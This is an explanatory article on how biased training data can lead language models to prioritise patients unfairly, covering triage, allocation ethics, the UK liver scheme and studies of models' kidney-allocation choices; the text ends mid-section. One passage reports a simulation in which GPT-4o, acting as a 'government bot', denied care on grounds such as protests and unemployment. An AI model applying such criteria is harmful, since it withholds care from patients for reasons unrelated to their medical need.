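# Allocational harms from biased training data: how language models can prioritise patients unfairly

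## What is an allocational harm in healthcare?

An allocational harm is an unfair loss of a resource or an opportunity. In healthcare, the resource may be a hospital bed, a donated organ, a package of home care, or an earlier place in a queue. Hospitals, insurers and care services decide who gets these things first, and some now use or test large language models for parts of that work. These are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. The records and writing they learn from reflect past inequality, so a model can move people up or down a queue for reasons nobody intended.

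Suppose an emergency department has eleven people waiting and three free treatment rooms. A language model proposes an order for treating them, based on a nurse's short notes on each person's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and history. Eight people will have to wait whatever the order, because there are only three rooms. An allocational harm occurs when one of the eight waits because of something that should not have affected the order, such as her surname or an unkind remark a doctor put in her file four years ago.

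Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency to decide whom staff treat first. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels:

| ESI level | Typical patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a life-saving intervention immediately |
| 2 | High risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress; should not wait |
| 3 | Stable, but will probably need two or more kinds of resource, such as blood tests and a scan |
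| 4 | Will probably need one |
| 5 | Will probably need none |

Worrying vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to the more urgent level 2. The nurse decides within minutes, with little information, and assigns the less urgent levels by predicting what the department will have to do for the patient. Undertriage, which means assigning less urgency than the condition warrants, harms the patient concerned. Overtriage, which means assigning more, is usually safe for that patient, but in a full waiting room it makes someone else wait longer.

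### Two kinds of harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocational harm from representational harm in 2017. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction that year in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said allocational harm arises when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", and gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, for example through a stereotype, even if nobody loses a resource. One of her examples was software that wrongly detects blinking when East Asian people smile.

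Representational harm can lead to allocational harm. For example, a clinician might write "drug-seeking" in the chart of a man who often comes to the emergency department with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The phrase does representational harm even if every later reader ignores it. If a language model learned from text in which such phrases mostly described patients whom staff did not take seriously, it may read his chart and put him at level 3, when the same pain in another chart would get level 2. He then waits behind people who are no sicker than he is.

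Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center have tested something close to this. They took real emergency records from two hospital systems and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of the two later got worse. They asked AI models which patient should go first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

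In a counterfactual swap, the model gets the same case twice, with one attribute changed. If the answer also changes, and does so over enough repeats to rule out the model's ordinary randomness, the attribute made the difference. The test doesn't require agreement on the correct level of urgency, so it is easy to run on thousands of cases, but this also means it does not show which of the two answers was right. A changed answer is not necessarily a fault, because some attributes matter medically. Lower abdominal pain, for example, has different likely causes in women and men.

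Researchers have claimed that stereotypes lead to people losing resources far more often than they have measured it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, describes representational harms as "often upstream" of allocational ones, and adds that benchmarks rarely capture the real-world disparities that follow from a model's text. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Many of the others only speculated that resources would be lost, typically because a stereotype would one day affect résumé screening. Whether a model writes stereotypes into a story is therefore only weak evidence of how it will rank patients.

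### From a score to a lost place

A model usually produces a score or a category, and a rule or a person turns that into a decision. The size of a distortion in the score doesn't alone determine whether the decision changes. Suppose six patients compete for three beds and a model gives them risk scores of 0.91, 0.85, 0.74, 0.73, 0.52 and 0.40. The three with the highest scores get beds. If an irrelevant detail lowers the third patient's score by 0.02, she falls to 0.72 and loses her bed to the fourth. If the same detail lowers the first patient's score by 0.10, he falls to 0.81 and keeps his.

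An audit that only compares average scores between groups will therefore miss some of the losses. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models score job applicants and student essays, filled a fixed number of places from the top of each ranking, and compared the gap in average scores with the gap in who got selected. The two gaps were closely correlated for the essays (0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but barely correlated for the job applicants (0.13). The applicants' scores were lopsided, with extreme outliers, and averages describe such scores poorly. Neither task is medical, and the models were small even for 2024, but the same arithmetic applies when a hospital has a fixed number of beds.

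Cut-offs differ between resources. A donated liver goes to one person. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients into five levels, so it has four cut-offs, and a small change in assessed urgency matters much more for a patient near the border between levels 2 and 3 than for one in the middle of level 4. In a consumer health app, the cut-off may be between "go to the emergency department now" and "see your doctor this week". A user wrongly given the second answer can miss care because she never seeks it, even though no other patient takes her place.

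Someone also has to choose the cutoff score for prioritising patients, and a model's good overall performance does not settle where it should be. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. This means that, given a random patient who became critically ill and a random patient who did not, the model scores the first higher roughly 87% of the time. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, so it does not show how many would be misclassified at a given cutoff. In the review's scenario calculation, AI-assisted triage would mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 more false alarms, each of which takes staff time away from other waiting patients.

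*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) shows the same dependence. The paper covers 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. With a 5% error tolerance, the best of them could rule an emergency in or out early for about half of users. A stricter tolerance would leave more people answering further questions.

A nurse can overrule a model's proposed order of patients, which should prevent some unfair prioritisation. How often this happens is uncertain. Cyberey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a model's predictions when the domain was unfamiliar to them. Even a very accurate score can be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing, as when a hospital ranks patients by expected cost to measure their need.

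### How a language model learns

A language model used for triage is trained in several stages, and each stage can affect the order in which it suggests treating patients. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the data used in each stage in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

During the main training on text, developers feed the model up to trillions of word fragments from websites, books and code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. In this stage the model learns grammar, medical facts and other patterns in the text, including how people tend to write about different kinds of patient.

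Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. A hospital or vendor can fine-tune the model further on its own records, but must then choose a target, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. If the target is the ESI level that nurses assigned in the past, the model learns both their skill and their habits.

Alignment training shapes how the model behaves. Usually, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. These people can be few or unrepresentative. Peking University hired 28 annotators for one such dataset. Over 13,000 volunteers contributed to another, OpenAssistant, and 89.1% of its annotators identified as male. Ziems and colleagues argue that skewed text in the first stage of training can teach a model assumptions about who deserves a service, and that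 the alignment stage favours the annotators' own norms about risk and proper behaviour. It seems unlikely that many of those annotators ever had to say who should get the last intensive-care bed, but a model will usually answer that question if asked.

### Where people use these models, and how well they do

Doctors now routinely use AI. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used it. Most uses have little to do with prioritising patients, and the term "AI triage" is used loosely and also covers conventional prediction models that work from vital signs and coded complaints.

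Summarising is the clearest current use of language models in hospitals. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a model built into the records system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documents. Such a tool doesn't rank patients, but a summary can influence a decision about resources. A social-care assessor may use one to set the hours of help a person gets, and an insurer's reviewer to decide whether to pay for a treatment. If the summary omits a fall or understates a symptom, the person's case looks weaker than it is.

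Tools that direct patients are moving from pilots into wider use. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. NHS England is adding an AI triage tool to its app, with more than 200,000 patients due to have it within a year and every user by April 2028. In the first trial, at a single practice in Sussex, NHS Surrey and Sussex counted 29% fewer people queuing on the phone, which is a measure of convenience and does not show whether the right patients got the early appointments.

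Consumer assistants reach far more people. In the United States, 16% of adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least monthly, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. OpenAI launched a dedicated health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. The often-repeated figure of 40 million users predates that launch by some days, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, so it refers to health questions to ChatGPT in general.

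Accuracy tests explain much of the hospitals' interest. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran six models on 1,303 messages that patients had sent through its online portal, and that GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians on the records of 79 real emergency patients. With only the information available at triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. Both tests used stored records, and o1 is now an old model. The o1 study also tested diagnosis rather than the ranking of patients by priority. Adam Rodman, one of its researchers, says in *Can Humanlike Reasoning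 Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that he sees the model as a second set of eyes and that deploying it would not by itself improve care.

Results for advice to the public are worse and more disputed. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, gender and circumstances. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the product undertriaged more than half of the true emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, attribute much of that to the exam-like prompts, which forced a choice among four letters. On an asthma emergency, three of the five models they tested chose the right letter in at most 24% of trials, but recommended emergency care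 every time when they could answer in their own words. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their experiment shows that the format can cause failures, but not how many of the product's failures it caused.

The format also affects some products more than others. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of prompts to OpenEvidence, an assistant for physicians. It undertriaged 12.5% of emergencies and overtriaged 68.0% of the cases that belonged at home. In a crowded department, the overtriaged patients would compete with everyone else for the same rooms.

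## When is unequal priority a chosen value judgement, and when is it a harm?

When there are more patients than beds, organs or treatment rooms, some patients will lose out, and that alone doesn't make the outcome unfair. *Prioritising time for communication in healthcare* (Björk, 2026) describes the task as working out which aspects of a case should influence the allocation and which should not. A patient can lose a place because she ranks low on a criterion the hospital chose, or because a model used a factor the hospital never chose, and she may have no way of telling which.

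### Every principle disadvantages someone

Doctors can't avoid value judgements by going on medical need alone, because, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Doctors can use tests to estimate how long a patient would live after a transplant, but they still have to decide whether someone who would live another 20 years should go ahead of someone who would live only five but will die this week without the organ. Even "need" has several meanings, which *Competing principles for allocating health care resources* compares. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel assess eight proposed principles for allocation, each of which disadvantages some patients.

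Seeking the greatest benefit can mean saving as many lives as possible, as in disaster triage. This gives lower priority to people who would probably die even with treatment. It can also mean gaining the most years of life, which gives lower priority to older people because they usually have fewer years left.

A further refinement is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. A measure used in the UK rated life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten extra years for a patient with that disability counted as 8.5. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. Adding up QALYs also ignores how they are distributed, so capping many people's teeth can produce the same total as treating a few people's appendicitis, even though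 each appendicitis patient gains far more. In the UK, the advisory body NICE uses QALYs mainly to judge which treatments the health service should pay for, a different task from ranking the patients in a ward.

Helping the worst off first can mean treating the sickest first, as emergency departments do. That makes sense when the shortage is temporary and the less sick person will still get treatment a few hours later. Donated livers are always scarce, so a patient whose disease is progressing slowly can be passed over for sicker people until he is as sick as they were, by which time a transplant may help him less. For this reason, Persad and colleagues reject sickest-first for organs. Worst off can also mean having had the fewest years of life, which favours the young. Applied strictly, that rule would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which they also reject.

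A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, even if one person stands to gain 40 years of life and another four months. First-come, first-served favours people who hear about the service early, travel quickly and don't have to arrange childcare, although it may look like a lottery. The remaining principles reward social usefulness, for example by vaccinating vaccine-factory workers first. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle shared out scarce dialysis machines partly on social worth, and critics attacked the policy for favouring parents and churchgoers.

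Persad and colleagues propose a system that combines several principles and gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. They respond to the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so an age rule treats people equally over a whole life. The public also seems to want a mixture of principles. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing* (2000), Cookson and Dolan worked out what principles of need, greatest benefit and equality imply for four patients, and reported that people in small-group discussions supported a combination of all three.

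The right mixture can also change with circumstances. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* (Küçükuncular, 2026) argues that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) follows need-based rules in ordinary times and switches to maximising outcomes in acute shortages. In 2020 the British Medical Association's pandemic guidance even raised the possibility of doctors withdrawing ventilators from patients with poorer chances. A language model trained on records from ordinary months would have learned little about the rules used in shortages.

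### Two beds and four patients

In this example, a hospital has two intensive-care beds and four patients who each need one. The third column below shows how much a bed would raise each patient's chance of survival. The last column multiplies that gain by the years the patient would have left, assuming for simplicity that every survivor lives to 84.

| Patient | Age | Gain in chance of survival | Expected life-years gained |
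|---|---|---|---|
| W | 71 | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| X | 66 | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| Y | 34 | 0.40 | 20.0 |
| Z | 29 | 0.20 | 11.0 |

If the hospital gives its beds to the patients whose chance of survival would rise most, W and X get them. If it puts the youngest first, Y and Z get them. Across 100 such groups of four, the first rule would save about 95 people who would otherwise have died, and the second about 60. But the second would gain more than twice as many years of life, 31 per group against 14.6. A hospital could choose either rule without miscalculating, because the choice depends on whether a life saved at 71 should count the same as one saved at 34, and medical data can't settle that.

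The table doesn't show who is sickest. Z might have a 5% chance of surviving without a bed and 25% with one, while W's chance might rise from 30% to 80%. Z would then be much sicker than W but gain much less from a bed, so a hospital that treats the sickest first would start with Z, while one that prioritises the greatest gain would put Z last.

Suppose the hospital adopts greatest gain as its policy, publishes it, and has a language model estimate the gains from patients' notes. Because someone wrote "non-compliant" in X's file years ago, the model lowers his estimate by 0.10, to 0.35, and Y gets the second bed with 0.40. X would also have lost his bed to Y under a youngest-first policy, but this hospital had promised its beds to the patients who would gain most, and he was one of them. No policy called for that deduction. It also defeats the hospital's own purpose, because W and Y together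 gain 0.90 where W and X would have gained 0.95, which means five more deaths for every 100 such groups.

All this assumes that 0.45 was the right estimate for X. If his past behaviour really did make the bed less useful to him, the model would have corrected a mistake. Behaviour can matter a great deal for some resources. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) compares two people waiting for a liver who both have twice the average risk of rejecting it, one because of an unfavourable immune system and the other because they are unlikely to take the necessary drugs. The paper finds no ethically relevant difference between the two predictions. UK guidelines already ask transplant teams to select patients who are likely to comply with follow-up. In the paper's survey of 172 UK adults, 69.8% of one group accepted lower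 priority for patients predicted not to take their medication, while 91.9% of a second group accepted it for a prediction unrelated to behaviour.

That argument doesn't easily apply to X. In intensive care, nurses give the drugs, so whether he takes his tablets at home has little to do with whether he survives the week. The word "non-compliant" also isn't a tested prediction. It might refer to a man who stopped a drug because it made him faint, or who missed three appointments because he had no way to get there. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) warns that models trained on clinical text may learn spurious links between urgency and non-clinical descriptions.

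### Four questions for sorting cases

Comparing X's loss with the loss he would suffer under a youngest-first policy suggests four questions to ask about any unequal priority:

1. Did anyone state the criterion before the decision?
2. Did someone with the authority to set priorities choose it?
3. Is it relevant to the stated aim?
4. Would the people who chose the rule endorse this result?

The answer to all four questions is yes for a published youngest-first policy. For the deduction from X's score, the answer to the first two is clearly no, and the answer to the other two is very probably no.

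The first two questions follow from Persad and colleagues' requirement that the public be able to understand, discuss and revise a legitimate system. Their paper describes US transplant programmes that kept very ill or old people off waiting lists that were supposedly first-come, first-served. The likely outcome of a transplant may be a good criterion, but patients can't challenge a criterion that nobody admits to using.

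The criterion is harder to state when it is implicit in a model. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard, to label medical AI tools with the values they apply, such as saving costs or favouring aggressive treatment. When Basu (2026) took up the idea in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, no experimental data existed to fill in such labels.

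The third question draws on Persad and colleagues' distinction between insufficient and flawed principles. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, and a hospital can repair it by adding another principle. Greatest gain, for example, is insufficient because it doesn't consider age. A flawed principle includes an irrelevant factor, such as how quickly a patient can get to the front of a queue, and adding more principles doesn't remove that factor. Lowering a patient's priority because of an irrelevant word is a flaw of this kind.

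The fourth question applies when the people who wrote a rule approved every part of it but didn't foresee the result. It is the hardest to answer, because someone has to ask them, and they may disagree with one another.

### A chosen rule can be unjust

A "clinical credit" system would ration care partly by how good a citizen the patient is. Anibal, Huth and colleagues (2024) simulated one with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Simulated misuse of large language models and clinical credit systems*. In 10 of their 11 scenarios, they had the model write summaries of a person's medical record and social credit record. The other scenario used only the social credit record, which covered the kind of information an authoritarian state might keep on someone's finances, online activity and obedience to the law. They then told the model to act as a "government bot" and decide whether the person should get a service.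 Its instructions listed medical criteria and others such as compliance with government policies, productivity as a citizen and risk to state security.

In all five healthcare scenarios, GPT-4o restricted care or related rights. It judged a man with severe COVID-19 unsuitable for priority access to intensive care, citing his medical risks but also his unauthorised protests, his online criticism of health policy and his low socioeconomic status. After the researchers told it to emphasise a mother's file, it denied priority to her seriously ill newborn partly because she was unemployed and had a criminal record. When a government official and a bartender both wanted an experimental procedure, it chose the official, although the bartender had more severe liver cancer.

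Anibal and colleagues see a risk that models favour the collective over individual rights. The scenarios are weak evidence of that, because the researchers supplied the unjust criteria and GPT-4o applied them. They show that GPT-4o would comply, at a time when OpenAI's usage policy prohibited automated decisions about social scoring and insurance. A separate experiment is better evidence of the models' own leanings. The researchers asked 15 models whether a government should consider making a colour-coded health app mandatory in a pandemic, with the colours restricting people's movement. Eleven answered yes, two answered yes with conditions, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no. All of these models are now old, and the experiment did not involve ranking patients.

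A real clinical credit system could pass all four questions. The state would have published the criteria and would have the legal authority to set them, the criteria would serve its aim of rewarding loyalty, and its officials would be pleased with the result. The questions can be used to identify where a priority came from, but a chosen priority can still be indefensible. Persad and colleagues similarly argue that a fair procedure is necessary but can't guarantee a just allocation. The man with COVID-19 would still suffer an allocational harm, and a more accurate model would only apply the unjust rule to him more reliably.

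### A legitimate rule can produce gaps between groups

Britain's way of allocating livers is a more difficult case, and it involves no language model. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to transplant centres by geographic zone, and then to patients by estimated need. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, planners first ran simulations comparing allocation by need, by expected survival after the transplant, and by benefit, meaning the net years of life gained. They chose benefit, which reduced waiting-list deaths in the simulations. The scheme began in 2018, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states its aim publicly. The scheme's score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

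So people with authority compared the options, chose one and said so, but younger patients still did badly. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations cite research which found that the score prioritises older patients because it predicts that they will benefit more. One reason they give is that the score counts only five years of survival, because its designers had no longer-term data when they set it up.

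Two hypothetical patients illustrate the effect of such a limit. A 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 33 with one, a gain of 30 years. A 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 13 with one, a gain of 12. If the scheme counts survival only up to five years, her gain falls to two years and his to four. He gets priority, although the scheme aims at years of life gained and her full gain is more than twice his.

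A gap between age groups therefore does not by itself show that the scheme is unfair. Some of the gap may follow from the scheme's aim, since older patients may die sooner without a transplant. But some of it comes from the five-year limit, which arose from missing data and works against that aim. Researchers also have several ways of measuring whether a gap is unfair, and these can conflict.

The case also shows that a rule can be corrected when identifiable people are responsible for it. After monitoring revealed an unintended consequence for patients with liver cancer, the scheme's managers adjusted the score. A wider review followed. In its September 2025 *NLOS* statement, PSC Support backed the review's draft recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable and to introduce an appeals process, but complained that some changes agreed earlier had not been implemented for more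 than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant has since reported in its *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review is complete and moving to implementation.

### Age and sex can be medical evidence

A youngest-first hospital gives younger patients priority because they are younger, while a greatest-gain hospital considers age only so far as it helps to predict survival. The 0.50 for patient W may already reflect his age, which is 71. If so, a model that then moves him down for being old counts his age twice, the second time under a rule that the greatest-gain hospital did not adopt.

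Sex can be evidence in the same way. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, and the standard equation also took account of age and sex. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for race as well. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) recount in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that designers had added race because it brought the estimates closer to direct measurements of kidney function. In 2020, major US hospitals began to object that the adjustment could delay patients' eligibility for a transplant and that it treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended a new equation, refitted without race, to balance accuracy against equity.

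Predictive value is therefore a minimum requirement for using such an attribute, but it may not be enough, because someone still has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the harm to patients the adjustment disadvantages. The task force made that decision openly. A language model that has learned the old equation from thousands of web pages may keep applying it even though no one has decided that it should.

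### Priorities that nobody chose

In X's case, the model departed from the hospital's rule, but often there is no rule. A clinic might ask a model whether each caller should go to the emergency department without saying how many unnecessary trips it would accept to avoid missing one real emergency. The model's answers will still imply such a number.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many unnecessary hospital trips a model treats as equal to one missed emergency. If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary trip, it makes sense to send the patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *R*). That threshold is about 9% when *R* = 10 and 50% when *R* = 1. The researchers asked each model for a probability, asked it separately for a recommendation, and found the *R* that best explained its behaviour across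 many cases. *R* varied considerably between models, and even between settings of the same model. Two models could both give a caller a 15% chance of an emergency, and one would send her to hospital while the other told her to wait.

Neither model is necessarily wrong. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic can reasonably want different thresholds. But nobody with authority chose the models' thresholds, so they belong in a third category, unchosen priorities, rather than among intended value judgements. Other experiments have found preferences of this kind. The 11 models in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) favoured justice over other values and mostly took it to mean equal shares, while *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that value priorities differed substantially from model to model.

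A priority that nobody chose may be one the hospital would gladly have adopted, or it may be a plain harm. If a model consistently favoured patients who write fluent English, the hospital wouldn't need a written policy to know that this was unfair, because fluency is irrelevant to any reasonable aim of an emergency department. Most cases will probably fall between these, and someone then has to adopt the priority or replace it, because a hospital that knows about the priority and keeps using the model unchanged has in effect chosen it.

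### Does intent matter to the patient who loses?

A serious objection to this distinction is that X loses the same 0.45 chance of survival whether a committee voted for youngest-first or a model reacted to a word in his file. Asking about intent may even help the institution, which can say that nobody meant it to happen. One patient quoted by PSC Support waited more than three years for a liver and had to give up work, and an explanation of the scoring formula's history would not have shortened the wait.

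The objection is right about the size of the loss, but intent affects what should happen next and who is responsible. If X lost his bed to a youngest-first policy, the people who wrote it owe him their reasons, and he or his family can campaign to change it. Adjusting the software would accomplish nothing. If he lost it because the model made a deduction for the word "non-compliant" in his notes, the hospital should give him back his place if there is still time, correct the model, and look for other patients with the same word in their notes. The hospital can't excuse itself by saying the deduction was unintended, because it put the model in charge of the estimates. A clinical credit system needs abolishing, and the officials who devised it are to blame.

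When nobody has chosen a model's priority, the remedy is to choose one and check that the model follows it. The ChatGPT Health results give some idea of how much this can help. In Mount Sinai's test, the product undertriaged more than half of the true emergencies. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, and found that it was very good at telling which cases were more likely to be emergencies, which suggests that the undertriage wasn't simply due to poor medical knowledge. When they told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They couldn't rerun ChatGPT Health, and its priorities didn't explain the whole shortfall, because even at the same rate of false alarms, it had caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's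 probability estimates would have allowed.

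## What priorities do language models apply when nobody sets them?

To learn what priorities a language model applies when nobody sets them, researchers give it many cases in which either answer is defensible and infer from its choices what it gives weight to. A hospital can't find these priorities in the model's code, and asking the model is unreliable because models sometimes choose differently from the values they state. Since the cases have no correct answers, researchers often put them to people as well, to compare the answers.

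### One kidney and two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a question earlier researchers had put to people. Each model knew the patients' ages, how much each drank before the diagnosis, and how many relatives depended on each. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these attributes, and the other five pairs forced a trade-off. Each model judged every pair 60 times.

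Like most people, the models mostly favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models matched this preference when the patients differed only in dependants, but not when they also differed in age or drinking.

To compare how much each attribute mattered, the researchers used eight patients, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking habit (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). Pairing each patient with every other gave 28 choices. The models and the 289 people who had answered the same questions agreed on the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four in between, people tended to give the most weight to age, while many of the models gave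 it to drinking.

People also made exceptions. They generally favoured a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker, but might choose the older patient if the younger one had also had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. This resembles a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order. The second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. If age comes first in such an ordering, no advantage in health can make up for being older, which a hospital might not want even if it wants age to count.

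The models differed from the majority mainly where people disagree with each other. When one patient was better placed on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. In pairs that earlier researchers designed to be controversial, most models often went against the majority. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting.

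People's answers varied much more than any model's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, while the share for each model was between 0.2% and 6.2%. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people used it in nearly all the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Other ways of declining to choose, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", were also rare.

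Fine-tuning changed whom the models chose but was much less successful at teaching them when to hesitate. The researchers collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four fairly small open models on 30 decisions per person (3,960 in all), and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the share of people's choices that the models predicted correctly from 54–58%, little better than guessing, to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so the models probably had little more to learn from three attributes, given that people disagreed with one another.

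In a version that allowed coin flips, models that had never flipped a coin began to do so after training. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

### When the only difference is blame

Drinking can count against a patient because it makes the transplant less likely to succeed, or because the patient seems to be at fault. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, separated these two reasons. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In their scenario, two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one smoked, drank heavily or used drugs. That patient has since stopped, and the doctor expects both to do equally well. The model can give the kidney to the patient without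 the habit, give it to the other patient, or decide randomly.

In the original study, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials, although in a related set of scenarios they had judged responsibility much as people do. The researchers call this combination the judgment-consequence gap.

| Question about the patient with the habit | People | Models |
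|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for not getting the transplant? (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit? (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Is missing out the patient's own fault? (1–7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The first three rows come from the related scenarios, in which nobody had to allocate the kidney. When the models did have to allocate it, they held the patient less responsible for the organ failure than people did, at 3.89 against 5.17 out of 7. One reason is that some versions said the patient couldn't have known about the risk, which changed the models' ratings greatly but people's very little. So part of the gap looks like a difference in judgement, but some of it remains even when the patient had known the risk. In those versions, the models' score rose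 to 5.07, close to the human average, and they still gave the kidney to the other patient in only 24.2% of trials.

The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers ask the questions. When they asked each one in a fresh conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. Some models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, which only 3.2% of people did.

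These results seem to contradict the earlier kidney study, in which models hardly ever flipped a coin. To check whether the wording was responsible, Hosseini and colleagues, who worked on both studies, offered five of the models "flip a coin" instead of "decide randomly". The models still chose it in 73.5% of trials. The researchers argue that age or dependants give a model an accepted reason to prefer one patient, while blame alone does not. The models in the earlier study did favour lighter drinkers, but nobody had told them that both patients would do equally well, so they may have been using drinking as medical evidence. The two studies also share only one model, Llama 3.3, so changes in how developers train models could explain some of the difference.

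A lottery is a recognised principle of allocation, and ethicists disagree on whether patients should lose priority for causing their own illness, so neither people's choices nor models' are factually mistaken. The practical risk is that a clinician sees the model describe a patient as responsible for their illness and assumes that its recommendation takes this into account.

### Equal shares and greater need

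*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* tested 11 models on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two actions that served different principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) or justice (sharing resources fairly). The cases had no ethical labels, and the models answered with a single letter. When one action served justice, the models favoured it, choosing it between 57% (Qwen3-14B) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time.

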